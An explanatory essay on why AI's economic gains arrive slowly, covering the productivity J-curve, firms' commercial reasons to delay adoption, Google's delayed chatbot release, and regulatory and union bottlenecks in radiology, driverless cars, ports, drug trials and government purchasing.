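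Among firms still operating in 2021, those that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8 percent more and sales by 0.5 percent more. The corresponding loss of sales between 2012 and 2017 had been about 2.6 percent, so the average firm had regained only about a fifth of it. The study's data end too early to show whether the rest came back. The true average may also be worse, because the growth figures leave out firms that failed.

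Younger firms did best. The estimates imply that firms less than about 13 years old had no initial loss on average, and the youngest later gained roughly 2 percent in labour productivity. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less at first than others. McElheran and colleagues suggest that young firms have fewer established routines to disrupt. This resembles electrification, where new factories could use motors well while old ones had to work around their shafts. If the pattern holds for newer AI, some of the gains may come from new firms replacing old ones, which could take longer than teaching existing firms to use it.

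It's uncertain how far these results apply to language models. An office can try a chatbot without stopping a production line, so its early losses may be smaller. But older factories lost routines that people used to share information, and offices depend on such routines too.

### How the J-curve could be wrong

The J-curve theory predicts poor returns before good ones, so it can excuse almost any disappointment. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores firms and industries on how much they could gain from AI, calls the J-curve "the definitive answer" to the question of where the returns are. Its calculations assume that benefits build up over 24 to 42 months, but it also notes that delays for major technologies can last 20 to 30 years. Someone who chooses between those periods after seeing the results could explain away decades of poor returns.

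In the worked example, output would still fall to 90 for three years if the redesign were useless. The difference would appear only in the fourth year, when output would return to 100 instead of rising to 115. Poor early figures are therefore compatible with the J-curve but are not evidence for it, so support for the J-curve has to come from other evidence.

If firms are building valuable new ways of working, they must be using staff time, trainers, consultants or software developers to do it, so researchers can look for this hidden investment directly. A firm that bought AI subscriptions and changed nothing else has no hidden asset that could explain its disappointing results. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to count purchases of software, research, design, training and organisational improvements, and found a J-curve in individual firms.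 This is stronger evidence than a high share price because it shows that the firms paid for something.

The later rise should also be larger in firms that invested more. If all firms improved equally, whether or not they had reorganised, the cause would more likely be better technology or a stronger economy. If firms that reorganised years ago are still no more productive than similar firms that did not, the supposed asset is probably worth little. The findings of the 1990s studies of computers fit these predictions fairly well, but those of the manufacturing study fit only in part, because the recovery was much smaller than the loss.

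Comparing countries provides a further test. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the stock-market method to listed firms in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They wrote the error in growth rates:

*g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>A*</sub> = *θg*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*(*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

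Here *g*<sub>A</sub> is measured productivity growth and *g*<sub>A*</sub> is the corrected figure. Hidden investment grows at rate *g*<sub>I</sub> and makes up a share *θ* of output, while ordinary capital grows at rate *g*<sub>K</sub>. If hidden investment is 10 percent of output and grows by 12 percent a year, while ordinary capital grows by 2 percent and measured productivity by 1 percent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points.

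In the United States the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019, mostly because of software. It was much smaller in the European countries and almost zero in Japan, yet productivity growth had slowed in all five countries. Hidden investment may therefore explain a good part of the disappointing American figures, but it can't be the main reason for the slowdown elsewhere.

The study also shows how confidence in the theory can affect the results. In some countries, investors appeared to value software or research at less than its cost, which would imply that hidden investment was negative. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the estimate for all five countries combined. They report that assuming zero hidden investment in those cases would not have changed their conclusions. Still, a value below cost could have meant that firms were wasting money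 on software, and the method excluded that possibility.

These estimates do not yet show the second half of the J for the United States. Official figures understated productivity growth in almost every year up to 2020, and no period of overstatement followed. The researchers think this is because American firms kept increasing their hidden investment, and they regard the faster productivity growth since 2019 as consistent with their account. In Britain, however, the error from investment in organisation reached 0.8 points and then changed sign after 2018, as the theory predicts when firms stop building and begin to benefit.

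## Commercial reasons to wait

The J-curve describes firms that have already begun to reorganise around a technology. Many others have not begun, and some are right to wait. Even a firm that is sure AI works may earn more by delaying if it has an old product to protect, expects the price to fall, faces high installation costs or fears expensive mistakes. Competition weakens each of these reasons, though not always enough to end the delay.

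### Profits from the old product

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does. If a monopolist earns 100 from its present product and could spend 50 to develop a replacement that earns 120, its income would rise by only 20, so it would lose 30 on the project. A newcomer with no existing product would earn the full 120 and make a profit of 70, so only the newcomer would invest. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist would mostly be replacing its own profits.

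A company that charges for software by the user could lose revenue by selling an AI agent. If the agent lets a customer manage with 40 licences instead of 100, the seller loses 60 licence fees and has to recover them in the price of the agent. A law firm that bills by the hour has a similar reason to delay using AI that cuts a contract review from ten hours to one.

The incumbent is assuming that it will keep the 100 if it does nothing. If it expects an entrant to take the whole market with the new product, it must choose between earning 70 by developing the product first and earning nothing, so it invests at once, even if no entrant has appeared.

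The threat is weaker when the entrant needs something the incumbent controls, such as customers' records or a sales network. The incumbent may also be able to cut the price of its old product so far that the entrant would earn only 40 from the new one. That is less than the development cost of 50, so an entrant that foresees the price cut stays out, and nobody develops the better product.

### Waiting for a better version

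Buyers have a different reason to delay if they expect prices to fall. Suppose a firm needs a system for the next five years. Buying it now costs 10 and saves 4 a year, for a net gain of 10. If the price will fall to 5 next year, waiting until then leaves four years of savings and a net gain of 11. Ignoring interest, waiting another year is better whenever the price will fall by more than a year's savings. Factory owners who put off electrification until power became cheaper made much the same choice.

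A falling price does not justify waiting forever. If the price halves again in the second year, from 5 to 2.5, the firm would pay 2.5 less by waiting but lose the 4 that the system would have saved it that year. The firm therefore buys after one year, even if the price keeps halving for a decade. It would wait longer only if the price kept falling by large amounts or the system saved little each year.

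Uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile even if the price never changes. Suppose the system costs 10 whether a firm buys it now or next year, and is equally likely to save 8 a year or nothing over a five-year period. Buying now yields an average net gain of 10. A firm that waits a year to see how the system works for others buys only if it is useful, so it gains 22 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 11. This works only if another firm buys first, because if every firm waits, none of them learns whether the system is useful. A small trial may provide much of the same information at a fraction of the cost.

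AI seems to improve gradually, which encourages buyers to wait because they have good reason to expect a better version next year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a paper from the FutureTech research group at MIT, tested whether AI takes over whole occupations suddenly or gets gradually better at many tasks, and found mostly gradual improvement. Neil Thompson, who directs the group, discussed the pattern at a June 2026 event recorded in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026). He welcomed it because it gives workers and governments time to prepare.

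Firms that rent AI by the month save little by postponing the subscription, since they usually get the next version anyway. They can, however, lose the money they spend adapting an early version to their work, for instance if employees spend six months building checks to catch mistakes that the next model does not make. This risk is a stronger reason to start with uses that need little adaptation than to avoid AI altogether.

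Competition can make it better for a firm to adopt now than to wait. A firm that would gain 10 by buying immediately and 11 by waiting does better to wait. But if a rival that adopts now would take business worth 2 from the firm while it waits, waiting yields only 9, and the firm does better to buy immediately. This pressure is absent when customers cannot easily leave, as with a water company or the only hospital in a town, or as long as all the rivals wait.

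### The cost of fitting a system to one firm

A general AI model often needs expensive adjustment before a particular firm can rely on it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* illustrates this with a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. The bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye, so a camera and an AI system that took over the task could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build.

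In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how much human visual work American firms could profitably automate. They searched a government database of occupations and found 414 tasks in private businesses that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker had to be. They then estimated the cost of building a system with that accuracy and compared it with the wages the firm would save over five years.

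Engineering was one of the largest costs. Based on an earlier project, the researchers assumed that a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. At their discount rate of 5 percent, a firm must already spend about $630,000 a year on a task to recover the engineering costs alone. At the bakery's wages, that would take about 220 bakers. The researchers call the size at which a system costs the same as the workers its "minimum viable scale".

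"Beyond AI Exposure", a study of computer vision, concluded that firms could profitably automate tasks accounting for 23 percent of the wages paid for visual work, or 0.4 percent of all pay in American businesses. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If the systems were twice as valuable as the workers, the share would rise only from 23 to 30 percent, because many tasks take up a small part of a few people's time.

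These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they rest on 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices, and assume that each system needs its own engineering project. General models can now process photographs according to written instructions, which removes much of that work for simple tasks. Svanberg and colleagues considered this possibility but doubted that general models would replace specialised ones. They expected progress to slow, a prediction that has held up poorly. They also argued that the necessary images are often private, which is still persuasive. For example, one manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and a general model is unlikely to have been trained on such images.

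A cheaper scenario in the same study, closer to present conditions, assumed free data and computing and a small engineering team costing $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards. The profitable share rose to 49 percent, but at the bakery's wages a firm would still need about 55 bakers. A ready-made phone app could avoid even those costs. However, the 12 or so hours a week it frees are spread across five people, so it saves no wages unless the owner cuts somebody's hours or finds them other work.

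In the newest estimate from the same research group, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, allowed firms to build a less accurate system and leave the rest of the task to people. If each firm built its own system, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8 percent of the pay for visual tasks, mostly by automating only part of a task. If all firms in an industry group shared one system for each task, the figure would be 96.7 percent. This increase comes entirely from spreading the cost of development over more users. The two studies used different methods, so the fall from 23 percent in the earlier study to 10.8 percent does not show that AI became less useful.

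Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often be permanent, because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For a simple task with two possible answers, using a system with four times the data, five times as many training steps and 20 times the size raised the share of human work replaced only from 80 to 91 percent. But their results support this argument mainly for firms that build systems alone. When one system per task served the whole economy, the best choice was to fully automate tasks that accounted for 95.8 percent of the pay.

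Bakeries all face the same fixed cost, so competition between them does not lower it, but a seller competing for their business could build one system for all of them and charge each a small part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that systems shared across the whole country could profitably do 88 percent of visual work, measured by pay, but they doubted that sellers would reach this scale quickly. Firms may refuse to share their data, and by one estimate as few as a fifth of sales attempts for business software succeed. The 88 percent figure also depends on competitive prices. Brookings warns that some of these services could become natural monopolies, and a monopolist could charge almost as much as the labour it replaces costs, leaving customers with little reason to switch.

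### When mistakes cost more than the savings

A system that saves a little on every case can lose money through a few mistakes. Let *s* be the saving per case, *L* the cost of a mistake and *h* the share of cases in which employees already make one. The system breaks even when its own error rate is

*e* = *h* + *s*/*L*.

Suppose a system saves $5 a case, each mistake costs $1,000, and employees make mistakes in 0.3 percent of cases. The system breaks even if it makes mistakes in 0.8 percent of cases. At 5 percent, the extra mistakes would cost $47 a case, more than nine times the saving.

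Thompson used that 5 percent figure at the Brookings event for answers by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced with better models. He added that AI summaries contain information that isn't in the original document 3 to 7 percent of the time. Averages like these are a poor guide to any one use, because mistakes vary so much in how often they happen and how much they matter, and a wrong film recommendation, for example, hardly matters.

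Firms can also pay people to check the output. If a check costs $3 a case and catches nine in ten mistakes, the saving in the example falls from $5 to $2, but the break-even error rate rises from 0.8 to 5 percent. Thompson described a car insurer that wanted an AI system to assess damage from customers' photographs and offer them a cheque. The system could not match the quality of the insurer's staff, so the company had it fill in a form instead, and an employee corrected errors such as mistaking glare for a broken windscreen. Thompson said this made the process eight or ten times as efficient.

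Checking helps less when a single mistake can be disastrous. If the system saves $5 per case and a mistake costs $2 million, it breaks even at one extra mistake in 400,000 cases. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that, a firm would need to see about 1.2 million cases without such a mistake, which would take 120 years at 10,000 cases a year. A single firm can hardly learn this from its own trial, so it has good reason to wait for evidence from many users.

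An AI seller with many customers could gather that evidence sooner and spread the cost of rare disasters across those customers. But Thompson said that model developers have a lot of bargaining power and that their contracts often leave the risk with the user. He expects technical standards to develop over the next five years and make users and their insurers more confident. Stronger competition might also lead some sellers to offer guarantees.

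Competition can also push firms to adopt AI too early when their customers bear most of the cost of its mistakes. If customers bear $900 of each $1,000 mistake, the firm counts only $100, and its break-even error rate rises from 0.8 to 5.3 percent. A careful firm may then lose business to a cheaper rival whose mistakes cost society more than its system saves. This depends on how easily customers can detect mistakes and whether the law makes the firm pay for them.

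### Why Google held back its chatbot

By late 2022 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but not released as a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and at a staff meeting the next month a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to an Entrepreneur article that drew on a CNBC report. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that Google worried the system would give answers that sounded right but were wrong.

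The replacement effect suggests that Google may also have waited in order to protect its advertising income. It made most of its money from advertisements shown beside search results, and people who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to look at them. OpenAI had no advertising income to lose. If Google's executives were protecting that income, they would be unlikely to tell thousands of employees, so their stated reasons cannot settle whether this was a motive.

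Much of what Google did could be explained either by concern about unreliable models or by a wish to protect its search advertising business. Dean said the company had been using language models "under the covers" in its existing products. Their mistakes were less visible there, and they left the advertising business intact. In March 2023, Google told worried staff that its new chatbot, Bard, was not search (Mollman, 2023). It may have said this to protect search or to excuse Bard's unreliable answers.

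Google also withheld its image generator, Imagen, from the public at first when it announced it in May 2022, though made-to-order pictures were little threat to search advertising. Fear of embarrassment explains both decisions, while the replacement effect explains only one. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a similar account at Stanford in December 2025. In the talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said the company had underinvested in AI and not taken it seriously enough. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that he also called Google "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". Brin has a reason to prefer this explanation, since timidity sounds better than protecting a monopoly, but admitting underinvestment doesn't make him look good.

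Caution about mistakes therefore has better support than the replacement effect, though the two are hard to separate completely. Google had more to lose from mistakes because its valuable search business depended on people trusting its answers. Suppose search earns 1,000, and a chatbot has a one in ten chance of hurting Google's reputation enough to cut that by 5 percent. The expected loss is 5, so Google would hold back a chatbot that would earn only 4, while a start-up with no search business to lose would release it.

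ChatGPT made it commercially riskier for Google to wait, though it did not make Google's models more accurate. Fortune (2023) reported that by the start of February 2023, Google had asked one of its AI teams to prioritize a response. CNBC reported that Google was also testing a question-and-answer search page. Google demonstrated Bard that month, little more than two months after ChatGPT appeared, and went ahead with Bard even though the demonstration went badly.

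Competition ended this delay within two years of LaMDA's announcement, partly because Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2017. ChatGPT and most other language models are built on this design. If Google had kept the design secret, it might have been able to stay cautious for much longer.

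## Regulation, licensing and organised opposition

Google gave up its caution because a rival could release a chatbot without anyone's permission. But in medicine, transport, energy and housing, a company with a better product often needs consent from a regulator, a union or the neighbours before it can sell anything. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that these industries are so large, and their obstacles so political, that AI could transform daily life without making the economy grow much faster.

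### Dourado's argument

Dourado examines housing, energy, transport and health because only big industries can change national productivity much. Americans spend about 18 percent of GDP on health. Media, the one industry he is sure AI will disrupt, needs no permits and makes up perhaps 2 percent of world output.

Dourado then argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds the four big industries back. Homes in large cities are expensive mainly because of land-use rules. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a nuclear plant or a power line faces years of paperwork, public opposition and lawsuits. The United States had banned supersonic passenger flights over land for 50 years. The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, or from $30 million to $1.5 billion for a trial with 3,000 patients. Dourado blames this increase mostly on the industry's own dysfunction.

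His last premise is that better AI will not remove these obstacles, because they come from politics and from people protecting their position. He once expected the internet to end estate agents' hold on home sales, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6 percent of the price of most American homes. If all his premises are right, total output will change little however good the models become.

The last premise is the least secure, because rules can change within the period a forecast covers. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the supersonic ban, for reasons unrelated to AI. Plenty of work in the four industries, such as hospital billing and turbine design, also needs no new permission. Dourado admits that he could be wrong. In the late 1990s he watched an online video at about one frame per second and concluded that the technology would never work. But he adds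 that he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would not contribute much to economic growth.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI multiplies productivity tenfold in industries that make up a fifth of the economy, and productivity in the rest does not change. The effect on total output depends on what people do with the cheaper goods.

If people want all goods in fixed proportions, they have no use for ten times as much software without more houses. Making the same goods as before now takes 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82 of the original workforce. When the spare workers move to wherever the economy needs them, output rises by 22 percent (1/0.82 = 1.22). If people instead keep spending a fifth of their income on the improved goods, they buy far more of them, and output rises by 58 percent (10<sup>0.2</sup> = 1.58).

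| Productivity gain in a fifth of the economy | Rise in output, fixed proportions | Rise in output, constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 22% | 58% |
| 100 times | 25% | 151% |
| 1,000 times | 25% | 298% |

With fixed proportions, output cannot rise by more than 25 percent, because the other four-fifths of the economy still need as many workers per unit as before. After the tenfold gain, the improved industries account for only 2.4 percent of costs, so improving them further adds almost nothing. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their share of the economy shrank, while the share of services that were hard to improve grew. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built Baumol's "cost disease" into a model of automation and concluded that growth may depend on "what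 is essential and yet hard to improve". In one version of the model, machines eventually do nearly every task, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are indispensable. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* offers some historical support, citing work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across industries had slowed American productivity growth.

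*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) restates the argument for recent AI and calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In slides for a talk with the same title, Charles Jones calculated that unlimited free software would make Americans only 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. The result depends heavily on whether people can change jobs. When production needs both halves of the economy in fixed proportions, making one half free would double output if all its workers could move to the other half, and add nothing if none could. A licensing rule can therefore slow growth in two ways, by keeping AI out of an occupation and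 by keeping out workers AI has displaced elsewhere.

Weak links do not rule out very fast growth eventually. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulated an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If every industry improves as computing has, growth keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation evenly across all tasks, whereas firms would have strong reasons to direct it at the bottlenecks.

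Coey's objection is persuasive when the bottleneck is a task that machines cannot yet do. When it is a law, engineers cannot remove it directly, and firms may have to spend the money on lobbying or on finding a way around it. Even then, AI companies could do well. Two percent of American GDP is roughly $600 billion a year, so they could earn enormous sums from industries too small to affect national growth much. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has used the same obstacles to argue that AI could become dangerous before it speeds up growth.)

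### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. A year later researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015.

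Writing in Works in Progress, Mousa gives three reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists: models do worse in hospitals than on tests, regulators and insurers are reluctant to accept a model that works without a doctor, and radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading scans. The law has not stopped companies from selling AI as an aid to doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 1,430 AI medical devices up to the end of 2025, and its radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). But according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article, only 48 percent of radiologists used any AI, and some models lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they moved to a different hospital.

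Radiologists spend about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI did this perfectly and could legally sign the reports, the same patients would need about 36 percent fewer hours of radiologists' time. Suppose, as an invented figure, that checking an AI's draft takes a radiologist half the usual reading time. AI would then save about 18 percent of the hours under present rules, and the requirement for a human signature would prevent the other 18 points of savings. Neither saving would necessarily reduce the number of jobs. Hospitals might order more scans if each radiologist could serve more patients, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that some tools will increase the workload hospitals expect of radiologists.

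People in the field disagree about how much the law matters. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could replace a great many radiologists now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that the technology isn't ready and that the change would move the risk to patients. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that Mousa understates the legal barriers, since some malpractice insurers refuse to cover any mistake made by AI. These barriers are partly a result of technical weakness, because AI is less accurate in unfamiliar hospitals, which gives regulators and insurers a good reason for caution. As models become more reliable, the legal limits will explain more of the remaining delay. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* reported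 that Aidoc's software had qualified for a programme that speeds up the FDA's review, though this is not an approval.

### Driverless taxis

American states set their own rules for driverless cars, which makes it easier to separate delays caused by law from delays caused by technology. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course without drivers in a race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Arizona's governor invited companies to test such cars on public roads in 2015, and the state required little of them. Yet Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public near Phoenix until October 2020, and the law can explain very little of the 15 years between the race and that launch.

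In August 2023, California let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, nearly three years after the company opened its driverless service in Phoenix. Regulation may not explain the whole gap, because San Francisco is also harder to drive in. Even if it did, it would account for less than three of the 18 years between the 2005 DARPA desert race for driverless cars and California's decision.

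Rules matter more once driverless cars work. By April 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but the testing permit New York City gave it that August still required a trained person behind the wheel. Unions have also organised against driverless vehicles. In 2023 the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed it.

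California could stop Waymo's competitor Cruise without stopping the technology because each company needed its own permit. In October 2023, less than two months after Cruise received the same permission as Waymo, one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and let Waymo continue. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo's own figures indicate, delaying them also means more people are hurt in crashes.

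### Ports

At American ports, the main restriction on automation is a union contract. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their employers agreed to raise wages by 62 percent over six years. In January 2025, the two sides settled their dispute over automation. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and links new semi-automated equipment to guaranteed jobs. Donald Trump, then about to return to office, had publicly supported the dockworkers.

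Rotterdam opened a container terminal with driverless vehicles in 1993, long before the dispute. Automation has been less profitable than its supporters expected, so when a port has gone without such machines for more than 30 years, workers' opposition may not be the only reason. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had cut their operating costs by 15 to 35 percent, but their productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 percent.

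West Coast dockworkers have a different union, and their contract has allowed automation since 2008. By 2024 only three of the dozen or so container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated extensively. Fear of local protests may have discouraged some of the others, but the high cost of rebuilding a working terminal also gave them a commercial reason to wait. Lifting the East Coast's ban would therefore probably not lead to rapid automation there. Better AI could change this by making the machines more productive, and the ban would then cost far more than it does now.

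### Drug trials

Drug trials are a legal requirement, but they also help to show whether a drug works. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, which raised levels of "good" cholesterol as intended. The company stopped the trial of about 15,000 people after 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Nobody at Pfizer knew beforehand that the drug was dangerous, and if it had gone on sale without the trial, doctors would have struggled to notice the extra deaths among patients who already had heart disease.

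The value of testing depends on how often inventors are right. Suppose a drug that works saves 1,000 lives a year, one that fails kills 200 a year, and doctors would use either for ten years unless a trial exposed the failure. A trial delays sales by one year. If *p* is the probability that the drug works, the average number of lives saved is

- without a trial: 10 × [1,000*p* − 200(1 − *p*)]
- with a trial: 9 × 1,000*p*

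Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval. In an invented example where a drug has a one in ten chance of working, selling it untested loses 800 lives on average, while testing it first saves 900. Here, AI would have to raise the chance of success above two in three before skipping the trial saved more lives than running it.

AI may increase the number of promising drugs much sooner than it reaches that level of accuracy. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress would still depend on the rate of approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the same problem. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether regulation would destroy the benefits of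 AI. Amodei said he worried less about laws restricting chatbots than about drug approval, where the pipeline "will get jammed up". He wants a lighter process because he expects the new drugs to work so well that their benefits will be obvious, whereas the present system dates from "an era of drugs that barely work".

Statistics support part of his case. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group to show that a drug raises the recovery rate from 30 to 33 percent, but only about 40 to show a rise from 30 to 60 percent. Highly effective drugs could therefore pass much smaller trials. Rare side effects, however, would be no easier to find. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Some harms also take years to appear. AI could shorten the paperwork and the search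 for volunteers, but until it can reliably predict these delayed harms, researchers will still have to wait to see whether they occur.

### How rules give way

One reply to Dourado is that places which permit AI will pull ahead and others will have to follow. In the fixed-proportions example, a country that let AI into a fifth of its economy could raise its output by at most 25 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3 percent a year, enough to roughly double America's usual growth. Voters elsewhere might notice, and companies could move to the successful country. But a builder in Texas can't supply a cheap home to someone who has to live in San Francisco, and a patient rarely changes countries to have a scan. Large economies also face less pressure to copy a small neighbour. A participant in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a forum discussion of Dourado's essay, suggests that restrictive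 rules would hardly matter if GDP were growing by 20 or 30 percent a year. As a reply to Dourado, this is nearly circular, because an economy with serious bottlenecks could not sustain that growth until it had removed most of them.

People who stand to gain a lot from a change can also pay its opponents to accept it. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the West Coast let employers introduce new machinery in exchange for about $29 million for pensions and guaranteed pay. This does not always work. In the East Coast agreement of 2025, employers granted a large pay rise and still had to accept the ban on full automation. Workers may refuse a deal if they doubt that an employer will keep paying once it no longer needs them. In housing, the people who would gain the most from new homes often live elsewhere and cannot vote in the town that refuses to build them.

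Those who gain from a technology sometimes overpower its opponents. Patel worried that moral panics and a patchwork of state laws would block useful AI, and mentioned a Tennessee bill that would make it a crime to train AI to provide emotional support. Amodei called the bill "dumb" but replied that most such bills never pass. In rich countries, he said, regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and would make a lot of money. He gave the example of advanced chip sales to China, which continued although he thought the case against them was clear. But the chip industry has a few rich companies with a direct interest in the decision, whereas future tenants and patients are scattered and poorly organised. Amodei's reply is therefore more convincing about whether AI companies will make money than about whether the public will benefit. He worries more about poor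 countries, where markets work less well.

AI might help the scattered groups by making political work easier. One suggestion in the forum discussion is that supporters of new housing could use language models to write letters for particular projects. Opponents could do the same, which would leave planning officials with more letters to read.

Emergencies can change rules faster than money or persuasion. Moderna's scientists designed their Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first Covid vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. Vaccines had usually taken many years. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, companies ran stages of testing at the same time, and officials reviewed the results quickly. Companies still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people, but the trials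 finished quickly, partly because so many people were catching the virus. Trials for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would not have that advantage. A housing shortage gets worse year by year without producing a comparable emergency. Dourado notes that even the pandemic brought only "modest telemedicine service". If AI caused the emergency, governments would probably tighten the rules, as California did after a single accident.

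Slow approval protects people only from uses of AI that need approval. A hospital must wait for permission to let AI read its scans, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without asking anyone. Jones argues more generally that a system with weak links improves only after people have strengthened nearly every part, but can fail when someone damages just one. Strict rules on hospitals, taxis and drugs could therefore delay many of AI's benefits while doing little to delay its misuse.

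## Governments as users and as claimants on AI income

Governments regulate AI, buy it for their own work, and tax the income that others earn from it. The British government wants to save £45 billion a year by making the public sector more productive, and AI is central to the plan (Horton, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). Its success depends on how fast public bodies can adopt AI and whether saving time also saves money.

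### Why public bodies buy slowly

A firm can buy a chatbot the same day it decides it wants one, but an American federal agency usually begins drafting a budget about 18 months before the year it covers. An agency that requested AI funding in spring 2025 could start spending it in October 2026, when the models it had tried were several versions behind. The agency must also specify its needs in writing before inviting bids, and losing bidders can challenge its choice.

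The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies about buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists six difficulties that all five shared: finding experts, protecting government data, the slow timetable of ordinary contracts, defining requirements, testing, and pricing. The list comes from interviews, so it doesn't measure how many months each difficulty adds. GAO also examined contracts at four agencies and found that none was systematically recording what it learned from them, so new purchasing teams may run into the same problems.

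Many AI companies charge by the token, a small fragment of text, but an agency with a fixed annual budget can't promise to pay for however much its staff use. In August 2025 OpenAI postponed this problem by offering each agency a year of ChatGPT for $1. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said in late 2026 that he expected federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory deals ended, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. If his forecast is right, some of the recent growth in federal use depended on temporary discounts.

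Other delays come after the purchase. A cloud service needs security approval before most agencies may use it, and approval through the US federal programme FedRAMP has often taken a year or more. The records may also be hard to reach. The American tax service, for example, still keeps taxpayers' accounts on a system that dates from the 1960s. People who lose a benefit can appeal, so an agency has to be able to explain each decision. Getting these decisions wrong can be expensive. From 2015, Australia's government used a simple automated calculation, later called Robodebt, to demand money from welfare recipients. The calculation was unlawful, and in 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

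Federal use of AI has grown quickly. At 11 agencies, reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). One "use" may be a trial by a few people or a system that serves millions, so these counts are a better measure of activity than of benefit.

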